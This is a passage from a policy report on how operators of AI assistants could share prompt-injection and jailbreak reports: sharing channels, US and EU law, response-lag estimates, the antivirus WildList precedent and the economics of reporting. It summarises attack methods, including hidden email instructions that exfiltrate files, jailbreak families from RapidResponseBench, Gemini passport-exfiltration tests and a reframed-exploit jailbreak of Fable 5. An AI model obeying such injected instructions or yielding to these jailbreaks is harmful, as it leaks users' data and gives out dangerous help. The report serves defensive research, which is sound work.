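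| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the recipient's organisation who need it | Run it on B's own test system |
| TLP:AMBER | The same staff, and clients who need it | Also warn customers who use B's assistant |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Also give it to similar companies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it as an open test |

These labels cause a problem for operators that use another company's model. The model provider is B's supplier, not its client, so a strict reading of TLP:AMBER would prevent B from reporting INSTRUCTION-X to the one company that could retrain the model. Even running the test would send the attack text to the provider if the model runs on the provider's servers. The sharing body would need to permit both the report and the test in advance.

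TLP also doesn't restrict what recipients do with a report, so the Forum's members have a list of permitted uses. A sharing body for B to F would need similar rules, for example on whether a member may train its models on the attacks it receives.

### The AI centre that the US government proposed

Many US industries, such as banking and health care, exchange information about threats through their own information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

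In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no launch date and said officials were still considering several options. They wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the centre well enough that the industry wouldn't later create a parallel group. The centre does not appear to have launched by December 2026.

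In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, argues against founding a new centre for AI threats. It considers AI one of many tools that attackers use and notes that phishing and malware have no centres of their own. IT-ISAC already has dedicated forums for AI-related threats, and the ISACs exchange information with each other through a national council. Each centre also knows its members' circumstances. IT-ISAC adds that the government can share any intelligence it has about AI threats through existing processes.

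IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this role, but its argument is reasonable when attackers use AI. A company can defend itself against a phishing email in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. IT-ISAC does not address attacks on AI systems, such as INSTRUCTION-X. A warning about such an attack is much more useful if it comes with a test. Existing centres could learn to distribute tests, and at least one of them, FS-ISAC, already deals with attacks on AI through its work with MITRE. The health sector's centre would also understand better than a general AI centre what a hospital's assistant may do with patient records.

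In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, says that some existing channels could probably be copied for AI threats, but that policymakers still have much to learn about which threats are fundamentally different.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created the clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) calls Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a coordination group between AI developers and providers of essential services, apparently the same body, since both accounts refer to the same order and July announcement. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse with CISA and the Department of War.

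AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for such flaws, collects reports, confirms that they are real, removes duplicates and helps decide which repairs are most urgent. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate repairs with software vendors. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building a system to share information about the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

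Gold Eagle handles software flaws found by AI, so it would be the wrong place for A to report INSTRUCTION-X, which is an attack on an AI system. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says companies should still report active incidents through existing channels. Both problems can occur in one product. For example, A's assistant might leak files because its software automatically loads images from the web. An AI tool could find this weakness and report it to Gold Eagle, and the vendor could patch it, but the hidden instruction might still work on B's assistant by another route.

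### Other contacts between developers and the US government

The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump formed in autumn 2026, has concentrated on incident reporting. In October it told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November it discussed national standards for such reports and for sharing cybersecurity information (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). These reports would go to the government, so B would benefit only if the government passed the attack patterns on.

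CISA has been missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force, although it would be an obvious agency to include. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure companies without CISA.

A dispute in June 2026 showed the problems with having no established channel. The government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Anthropic objected that the cause was only a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the two sides lacked a shared factual basis and had to invent rules as they went along. A test case that both could run would have shown how often the jailbreak worked and for which requests, though they could still have disagreed about how dangerous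 the answers were.

Hersman proposes a permanent centre where government staff and AI developers could exchange classified information, especially about biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Developers would learn what real attackers are trying to do, and intelligence agencies would learn about suspicious use of the models. This could improve the tests that large developers run, but it would do little for Company B, whose staff probably have no security clearance.

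### Legal protection for sharing in the United States

A's lawyers will ask whether anyone could sue A over the report. The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. The law protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat indicators or monitor their own networks for security purposes. It also protects them under antitrust law, keeps shared information confidential and limits how regulators can use it, as Wiley's alert explains.

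The law defines a cyber threat indicator broadly enough to include a method of defeating a security control. INSTRUCTION-X probably qualifies because it is meant to get past A's controls and take private files. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write offensive text is less clear, because it defeats a safeguard but may not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, which the law is meant to protect. The law also requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat, so A would have to clean the report anyway.

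The law originally ran until 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Congress had not renewed the law as of 23 November.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support this, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill after a procedural vote failed in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. A White House official told The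 Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

If the 2015 law expires, companies can replace some of its protection with contracts. Members of a sharing body can promise each other confidentiality and limit how they use reports, but those contracts can't stop a customer from suing or a regulator from investigating. The Forum built its own legal framework to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so its exchange may depend less on the 2015 law than a new body for B to F would.

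Companies also lost some protection for face-to-face discussions. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced an older council for infrastructure companies with the ANCHOR-CI programme. The programme's founding document omits the liability protections that participants had relied on, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A written report with a TLP label may therefore be safer for a company than a frank conversation about the same attack, at least while the 2015 law is in force.

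### Channels in Europe, the UK and Asia

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange information on threats, near misses and attack techniques. Unlike the US law, it has no expiry date. Its wording is broad enough to cover INSTRUCTION-X, but companies still have to set up the exchange themselves and follow data protection rules.

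The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An attempted attack that A's assistant resisted would normally fall outside this requirement. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to turn the reports into tests for other companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute receives the full set of attacks from the Gray Swan contest, so it is one of the few bodies that could compare attacks across many developers' models, although contest attacks differ from those that operators see. In 2025, government institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the UK tested AI agents together. Exercises like this help governments agree on how to run and score a test, and B to F would also need such agreement. However, they don't give the institutes a regular supply of attacks from operators.

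Companies outside the US can also contribute to MITRE's work. Siemens, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Fujitsu and the Singaporean security company Ensign InfoSecurity took part in the recent expansion of ATLAS. The national response teams of Japan and Singapore, JPCERT/CC and SingCERT, already warn companies about conventional attacks and could also warn them about attacks on AI systems.

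### How much the channels reveal about themselves

A has to choose a channel without knowing how well any of them works.

| Channel | Would it take INSTRUCTION-X from A? | Do shared items become tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Only through a member, and only if serious enough | Members may do this; the Forum has built some evaluation datasets |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Yes | Not public; code for emulating some attacks is planned |
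| Existing ISACs | Probably, if A is a member | Not public |
| AI-ISAC | Not in operation | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | No, because it handles software flaws | The intended result is a patch |

Neither the Forum nor MITRE appears to have published how many attacks its members share or how long a report takes to reach them. Cunningham and Dotter count the additions to ATLAS, but that count is a poor measure of how active the private exchange is, because new catalogue entries can come from published research as well as from submitted incidents.

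Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because detailed accounts of shared jailbreaks could help attackers. The monthly number of reports, the median time to delivery and the share of reports that members turned into tests would reveal much less. With these figures, A could tell whether an exchange is active before spending staff time on a submission.

### Who is left out

Small operators have the hardest time joining these sharing arrangements. They can't join the Forum, they may have nothing to submit to MITRE, and many ISACs charge for membership. A company with one security employee may also be unable to process a STIX feed or build tests from it.

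Such a company depends mostly on its model provider. If the provider belongs to the Forum, a fix based on another member's report can reach the company in the next model update. But the company won't learn about the attack, and a better model doesn't correct the company's own mistakes, such as giving the assistant access to every file.

Because operators can run open-weight models privately, the developers of these models see little of the traffic and can't update copies already in use. Meta has released open-weight models and belongs to the Forum, but Nvidia and Reflection, which also offer them, are not among the six companies. The White House says Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, without naming them, but their inclusion helps only with software flaws.

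Chinese developers are also outside the Forum, and the reported cooperation against Chinese model copying makes their admission unlikely. Yet companies around the world run their open-weight models. In the Gray Swan reruns, more attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model tested. An operator that uses it may need shared attack reports more than any Forum member does. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, but it intends to start with other frontier AI developers.

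## How fast can shared tests catch up with a new attack?

Suppose companies B to F belong to a sharing body that accepts Company A's report on INSTRUCTION-X. Each of them stays exposed until it has tested its own assistant and fixed any weakness it finds. B's response lag starts when the attacker first uses INSTRUCTION-X anywhere and ends when B finishes its repair, so most of the lag may pass before B hears about the attack.

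### Where the time goes

Catching up with a new attack takes six stages: detection, confirmation, anonymisation, distribution, conversion into a test, and repair. No operator appears to have published a complete timeline for a shared attack on an AI system, but there are figures for some stages.

Detection is the hardest stage to predict. In conventional security, Bouwman and colleagues found that when two vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one listed it a month later on average. Counting uses of the attack can be more useful than counting days. If operators have a 5% chance of noticing each use, the first one they notice will be the twentieth on average. An attack used only ten times has a 60% chance of escaping notice altogether, and faster work in the later stages can't make up for that.

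Confirmation can be quick, because A can replay an email 20 times in an afternoon if an analyst is free. Anonymisation also depends mostly on people. Software can redact an email in seconds, but A's lawyers may want to read the result. Distribution takes 12 hours on average if members check the server once a day, and much longer if they wait for a catalogue such as ATLAS, which MITRE updates monthly. Conversion took Fang and colleagues' software 28 minutes per attack, but they estimated a delay of weeks or months when people do the work manually.

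Repair times depend on the kind of repair. According to the trade publication VentureBeat, OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT Agent fixes vulnerabilities within hours, compared with weeks for ordinary software patches. Gavish explains that Google can act quickly on some injections because several defences in Google Workspace are fixed rules, such as which tools the assistant may use in sequence or when it must ask the user for confirmation. Staff can change these rules through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model.

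### How much of the attack is still to come

The durations in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Days | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 4 |
| Confirmation | 1 | 5 |
| Anonymisation | 2 | 7 |
| Distribution | 1 | 8 |
| Conversion into a test | 1 | 9 |
| Repair | 3 | 12 |

Whether 12 days is fast enough depends on how long attackers keep using the attack. If they use it evenly over T days, the share of uses still ahead after a lag of L days is

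1 − L/T.

With T = 30 and L = 12, 60% of the uses are still ahead. But attackers may use an attack heavily at first and then move on. If use halves every h days, the share still ahead is

2^(−L/h).

With h = 5, only 19% of the uses remain after 12 days.

| Total lag | Still ahead, even use over 30 days | Still ahead, use halves every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 87% |
| 6 days | 80% | 44% |
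| 8 days | 73% | 33% |
| 12 days | 60% | 19% |
| 40 days | 0% | 0.4% |

Automating the conversion would save about a day in this example, raising the 19% to 22%. B would gain more from a temporary block on day 8, when the report arrives, because 33% of the uses would still be to come. The block might stop only some of them, but B could keep it in place while it builds the test and a proper repair.

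These shares are upper limits on what sharing can prevent. If half of the remaining uses target members, and members' repairs stop 80% of those, the 60% falls to 24% and the 19% to about 8%.

Some attacks last long enough for a slow feed to help. Khodayari and colleagues, for example, traced the injections on many web pages back a year. But most of those pages were left in place for any AI system to read. An attacker who picks targets and watches the results has more reason to change methods quickly.

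### The antivirus industry's shared test set

Antivirus companies built a test set from field reports in the 1990s. The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList around 1993, after noticing that only a small percentage of known viruses seemed to cause real infections. Volunteers around the world reported the viruses they encountered, and testers checked whether products detected the ones on the list. Virus Bulletin, a publication that tests antivirus products, expected products to detect every virus on the list.

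A virus entered the main part of the list only after two volunteers had reported it. A virus with a single reporter went into a second part, which testers normally ignored. Bontchev, one of the volunteers, wrote in *The WildList*, a 1999 critique, that a virus took at least a month to get listed. The organisers also asked volunteers to hold back a report until they had samples from two independent sources. Two reports could still stem from one incident, because several volunteers worked for partners or distributors of the same antivirus company and passed samples along.

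A rule like this can cause a significant delay in a small pool. In the earlier example of six independent operators, each with a 10% chance per week of seeing an attack, the first sighting takes a little over two weeks on average. A second operator sees the attack after four weeks on average, so a two-reporter rule would add almost two weeks to the lag.

The publication cycle added more delay. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, reported that the list for a given month usually came out about 40 days after the month ended, when its entries were 40 to 70 days old. Many testers used a three-month-old version to give vendors time to add the viruses, so a virus could be five months old before they tested a product against it.

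Much of the work was manual. Volunteers had to wait for a form and return it quickly, and nobody could stand in for one who was ill or on holiday. In May 2007, only 11 of the 84 listed volunteers had anything to report. The list had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while Marx and Dessmann's test laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the files were variants of the same malware and the list covered only malware that spreads by itself.

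Bontchev could estimate how many infections by one virus went unreported because it sent a file to his company's server each time it spread. The files indicated tens of thousands of infected computers, but the company received only two reports of the virus that included a sample. He suggested that antivirus products report infections automatically, if the user agreed, after removing the contents of the user's documents. Marx and Dessmann also recommended automation, and estimated that the list could then appear two or three days after the end of each month. Antivirus companies were already exchanging their own monthly collections within a week.

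In *Call of the WildList*, Harley and Lee mention another common objection, that participants had access to the test samples. A vendor could add detection for exactly those samples and score 100%. Marx and Dessmann proposed testing products as they had been at the end of the reporting month, before the vendors received the list. A sharing body could do the same by running INSTRUCTION-X on the version of B's assistant that was in use when A first saw the attack. The result would show how exposed B was at that time, whereas a pass today shows only that B has since caught up.

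Virus Bulletin's *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (2007) predicted that the WildList would "evolve or die", and it eventually closed. The industry's testing standards body, AMTSO, had meanwhile launched the Real-Time Threat List, through which testers, vendors and academics share malware samples, web addresses and data on how common each threat is. AMTSO later opened a second system, the ThreatList, to fill the gap the WildList left. It invited the WildList's former volunteers to take part and asked for a steady stream of their most common samples and previously unknown attacks. AMTSO halted the ThreatList after trials in 2024 and 2025 and planned to move its main features into the Real-Time Threat List.

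AMTSO (2025) reported in April that the Real-Time Threat List was receiving over 75,000 new samples a month, nearly a third of which appeared there first. These are AMTSO's own figures, and they don't show how soon testers used the samples.

A sharing body for AI attacks can avoid much of the WildList's delay by accepting a single report. The WildList required a second report to show that a virus was spreading. B mainly needs to know that INSTRUCTION-X works, and A can confirm that by replaying it. Later sightings could help members decide which tests to run first. But a privacy threshold that hides a pattern until several members have reported it would bring the delay back.

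### Learning to block an attack from one example

Even a fast report contains only one or a few wordings of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that no defence stops every jailbreak, so developers should watch for new ones and adapt quickly. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tests how well a defence can block a whole jailbreak pattern from so few examples.

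The benchmark contains six kinds of jailbreak. In one, an attacking model keeps revising a request until the target answers. The others hide the request in a different task, get the model to answer with a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers, approach the subject gradually over several turns, or encode the request. Peng and colleagues ran each attack on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defences could learn from examples in the first set. The second set tested them against the same attacks, and the third tested them against modified versions, such as requests encoded in a different way.

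Five defences relied on generated variants of observed jailbreaks, which they used together with the original jailbreaks and harmless prompts. To produce the variants, a language model summarised the strategy of an observed jailbreak and then imitated it for other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack, and some of the variants were faulty imitations.

| Defence | How it works | How it did |
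|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Fine-tunes a safety classifier that checks the user's input | Best on both the same and the modified attacks |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on modified ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of the prompts | Also lost much of its effect on modified attacks |
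| Guard with examples | Shows the safety classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on modified attacks than the previous two |
| Protective suffix | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on modified attacks; gained little from more variants |

Retrained on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on the modified ones. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if the attacker modified it. The results are averages over three target models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

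The variants contributed a lot to this result. When the guard learned only from repeated copies of the single example, attacks from the two test sets combined still succeeded 12% of the time. With the full 1,000 attempts, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Which model wrote the variants mattered less, although going from the weakest to the strongest reduced the guard's remaining failures by about 40%.

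Peng and colleagues also measured how often the defended systems refused harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. All five defences increased refusals, by a margin the researchers considered acceptable, and the retrained guard increased them least. This test was fairly easy for the guard. Its harmless training prompts came from the same collection, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as the newsletter that quotes an injection.

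A single example was enough, which is encouraging for a sharing body because one report from A might let B train a filter against many versions of an attack. But the six attacks were all jailbreaks, so the figures don't directly apply to hidden instructions such as INSTRUCTION-X. The "modified" attacks were also still versions of known patterns, and no attacker studied the retrained guard and adapted to it. The benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, on the assumption that a later review finds the successful jailbreaks. It doesn't measure how long it takes to get those examples.

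Google now uses a similar process in Workspace, according to Gavish. Staff reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates, classify it and assign it to a team. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which staff divide into training and validation sets. Google uses these variants to retrain its classifiers, revise the instructions for defences that rely on language models, and harden Gemini. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each changed defence. Gavish reports that the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but gives neither attack success rates nor the time from discovery to repair. Google still aims to make retraining fully automatic.

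### Attacks that developers find first

A developer can also search for new attacks before outsiders use them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google began by attacking Gemini manually, but people couldn't keep up with the pace of new versions. Google now runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions.

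In one scenario, the user's conversation contains a passport number, and the user then asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which contains an attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the mail function with the right passport number and the attacker's address. Attack programs improve the email's text over many invented conversations, then test it on 500 new conversations, so the text must work without any knowledge of the private information.

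In every scenario, at least one of three attack programs found a text that worked against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of the new conversations. The public version had additional safeguards. A fourth program turned successful attacks into thousands of varied ones, which Google used mainly to train Gemini 2.5. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers' success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases when they could adapt to the defences Google tried on Gemini 2.0.

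Google DeepMind (2025) says this work significantly increased Gemini's protection against indirect injections. Shi and colleagues found that training on attacks need not make a model noticeably worse at other tasks, although many researchers had feared it would. But they warn that nobody can list every possible attack, so the software around the model needs its own defences.

The internal attacker that OpenAI built for its Atlas browser has found attacks that were new to the company. In one, a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. One new class of attacks led to the December 2025 security update. If no outsider had used those attacks yet, OpenAI made the repair before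 there was a victim, and sharing observed attacks can never make a repair that early possible. But OpenAI can't be certain that none had, and it hasn't said how long the repair took.

In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, the AI attacker it had used in training GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that GPT-Red drops attacks that fail and develops the ones that work. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers, outside red teams and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

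Outside experts can work in a similar loop. The UK AI Security Institute searched for jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the institute tested them again.

These internal searches complement sharing but can't replace it, because they explore scenarios that the developer has built, and real attackers may try something else. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) notes that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A company learns about such changes from attacks on deployed systems. Google and OpenAI both add outside attacks to their internal loops, so they evidently don't consider their own searches sufficient.

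Customers also benefit unevenly. B gets a more resistant model when its provider releases an update, but the provider hasn't necessarily tested B's combination of tools and permissions. B would gain more if the provider also shared newly found attacks as test cases. B could then run them before any attacker did, and its response lag for those attacks might end before their first use. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows such exchanges among its members, but B isn't a member.

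### Victims that a feed can't protect

If INSTRUCTION-X was new when it reached Company A, no feed could have warned A. The other companies benefit only if the attacker reaches them later. An attacker who sends the email to all six in one afternoon will finish before A's analyst replays it.

How much a delay matters depends on the harm that one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response more suitable when each failure does little damage and the attacker needs many successes. If someone uses a jailbreak to produce spam for weeks, blocking it on day 12 still prevents much of the spam. But if an attacker steals a hospital's patient files with the first successful injection, a later fix can't undo the theft. For actions like that, a company needs limits that don't depend on knowing the attack, such as preventing an assistant from opening private files while it reads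 a stranger's email.

A feed can also be slow because a new attack doesn't fit its categories. When the Win32/SKA virus appeared, the WildList's organisers and volunteers argued for months about whether it was a worm and whether worms belonged on the list. Meanwhile, Bontchev recalls, it became one of the most widespread viruses. Marx and Dessmann cite figures from the antivirus company Panda Software showing that by the first half of 2007, Trojan horses, which don't copy themselves, made up 83% of newly discovered malware, but the WildList still excluded them. A sharing body that accepts only jailbreaks and prompt injections could make the same mistake, so its form should include a category for anything else.

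B may be unable to repair a weakness quickly even if the report arrives on the first day. Suppose B's assistant reads outside mail and private files in the same session, with the same permissions. B can train a filter on variants of INSTRUCTION-X within days, but an attack built differently could still exploit those permissions. To separate the two kinds of access, B might have to redesign the assistant and give up some of its features.

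According to VentureBeat, monitoring only a sample of ChatGPT Agent's activity missed critical attacks during testing, so OpenAI required monitoring of all of it. Operators can prepare for attacks that need more than a filter change by building controls that switch off individual abilities. On the day the report arrives, B could use such a control to stop its assistant from sending files, even if the redesign takes months.

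## Why would a company report an attack, or keep quiet?

Company A may have a clean report on INSTRUCTION-X, a working test and a channel that would accept both, and still decide to tell nobody. A would do the work of reporting and take the risk, while the benefit would go to companies B to F, some of which may compete with it.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a company loses 3 by reporting an attack, counting staff time, legal advice and risk, and the only other company in the pool gains 5 from the report.

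| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A stays silent | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

If both companies report, each gains 5 from the other's report and loses 3 by making its own, for a net gain of 2. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. If B reports, A gets 5 by staying silent instead of 2 by reporting, and if B stays silent, A gets 0 instead of −3. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and gain nothing.

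In a larger pool, companies gain more from sharing, but each still has the same incentive to keep quiet. If all six companies reported, each would receive five reports worth 25 in total and lose 3 by reporting, for a net gain of 22. Any one of them would still be better off by 3 if it kept quiet.

A sharing body can change the choice by sending reports only to companies that contribute. If B reports, A now gets 2 for reporting and nothing for silence. If B stays silent, A still loses 3 by reporting. A should report if it thinks the chance that B will report is above 60%, the point at which the expected gain (0.6 × 2) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 3). Two outcomes are now stable, one in which both report and one in which neither does, so a new pool can fail because its members expect it to. The sharing body could avoid this by stocking the pool with useful attacks, for example from competitions,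 before anyone joins.

Companies can satisfy the condition with token contributions. Say A copies a jailbreak from a public forum, losing 0.5 in the effort of writing it up, and B gains 0.5 from it. If B sends a real report, A nets 4.5, compared with 2 if A had also sent a real report. If both send tokens, each gains 0.5 and loses 0.5, so neither benefits overall even though both contributed. MITRE considers organisations for its trusted group after they submit an incident, which could also attract tokens unless MITRE checks how useful each submission is.

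A stricter sharing body could count only attacks that work in a replay and are new to the pool. That would exclude copied jailbreaks, but it would also exclude honest members that saw nothing new. It would also discourage members from reporting second sightings of an attack, which show that a pattern is spreading. Recipients could instead rate each report by whether the test exposed a weakness in their own systems. Members would find these ratings harder to cheat, but recipients would have to admit their weaknesses.

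Repeated exchanges give members another reason to report. Suppose A and B exchange reports every month, and B cuts A off for good after one silent month. A can take 5 once, or 2 a month for as long as the arrangement lasts. If the chance that it continues for another month is δ, reporting is better when

2 / (1 − δ) > 5, so δ > 0.6.

This works only if B can tell that A is holding something back. A company that hides an attack looks the same as one that never saw it, so B can't fairly punish A for a month without reports.

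### Economic models and later experience

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that choose how much to spend on security and may share what they learn. Sharing lets each firm reach, for less money, the level of security it would have chosen alone. Each firm then spends less, and security across the group can rise or fall. Without a suitable incentive, each firm tries to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information, and all of them invest too little. This suggests that an AI operator might cut its own red teaming once a shared pool supplies it with tests, leaving the pool with fewer new attacks.

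Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, modelled firms that compete for customers. In their model, a firm that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is more valuable in industries where customers can easily switch between products, and that larger firms benefit more from it.

The result on size does not necessarily contradict the earlier example, in which a pool helped a large provider much less than it helped small companies, because the model measures profits rather than sightings. Stopping one more attack may be worth far more to a provider with millions of customers.

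Both papers use mathematical models and predate today's AI systems, but later experience is consistent with their concern about free riding. In June 2018, Marks reported in Nextgov's *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Share Cyber Threat Info with Homeland Security* that about 190 companies and other organisations outside the federal government were receiving data from the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange, but only six were sending any. Free access and legal protection were not enough to get most recipients to report. This doesn't prove that they were deliberately free riding, since some may have lacked the staff or software to contribute.

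### What reporting costs, and how to lower the cost

The cost of 3 in the example combines several different risks, which need different remedies.

A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. A confidential report should cost much less unless it leaks, and the sharing body can reduce the risk by releasing the attack pattern without naming the company that reported it.

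Another reason for AI developers to keep quiet is that they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for every model, so a developer that reported a jailbreak would stand out less. But a developer that searched hard for jailbreaks could still look worse than one that barely searched.

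Liability is harder to deal with. A's report would show that A knew about a weakness on a certain date, which could help a customer who sues A over a later theft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could stop developers from documenting risks, and argue that it also gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of harmful request), with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave acknowledge that disorganisation or a staff shortage could also explain the silence.

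The usual remedy is a law that protects companies from liability for sharing, like the US law of 2015. Such a law should still let customers sue over the harm the attack caused. If it protected A from every claim related to INSTRUCTION-X, A would have less reason to fix its assistant.

Competition law is a concern because rivals that meet to discuss attacks could also discuss prices or release dates. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can reduce the risk by sending technical reports through an intermediary and keeping business plans out of them. An agreement to delay a new model until every company had fixed a jailbreak would be harder to defend, even if it made users safer.

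Some companies will not want to help their rivals. The Gray Swan reruns suggest that this problem is worst for the best-defended companies, whose reports help weaker rivals more than the rivals' reports help them. Suppose contributing costs company A 3, its reports are worth 5 to company B, and B's reports are worth 1 to A. A would then leave the pool even if access depended on contributing. The remedy is to pay A for its reports or do most of the work for it. If the sharing body did the anonymisation and legal review, A's cost might fall below 1. Gal-Or and Ghose's result gives some reason for optimism, since it implies that close competitors can gain more from sharing than firms in separate markets.

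A voluntary report can also create legal trouble for the company making it. If INSTRUCTION-X leaked a customer's personal data, EU law would normally give A 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. Sharing the attack wouldn't create this duty, but the report would record when A knew. A's lawyers might therefore delay the report until they had finished their own analysis, and B would get the warning later.

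A law could address the Frontier Model Forum's concern about reporting obligations by providing that a report to a sharing body doesn't count as an official notice or an admission of fault. A company would still have to notify the authority, but its lawyers would have less reason to delay its report to the sharing body.

### Fable 5: a jailbreak report that took a model offline

A case from June 2026 shows how much a report can harm the developer of the affected model. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners working on cyber defence.

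Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers reportedly used a very simple method, which Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes as presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code.

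After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

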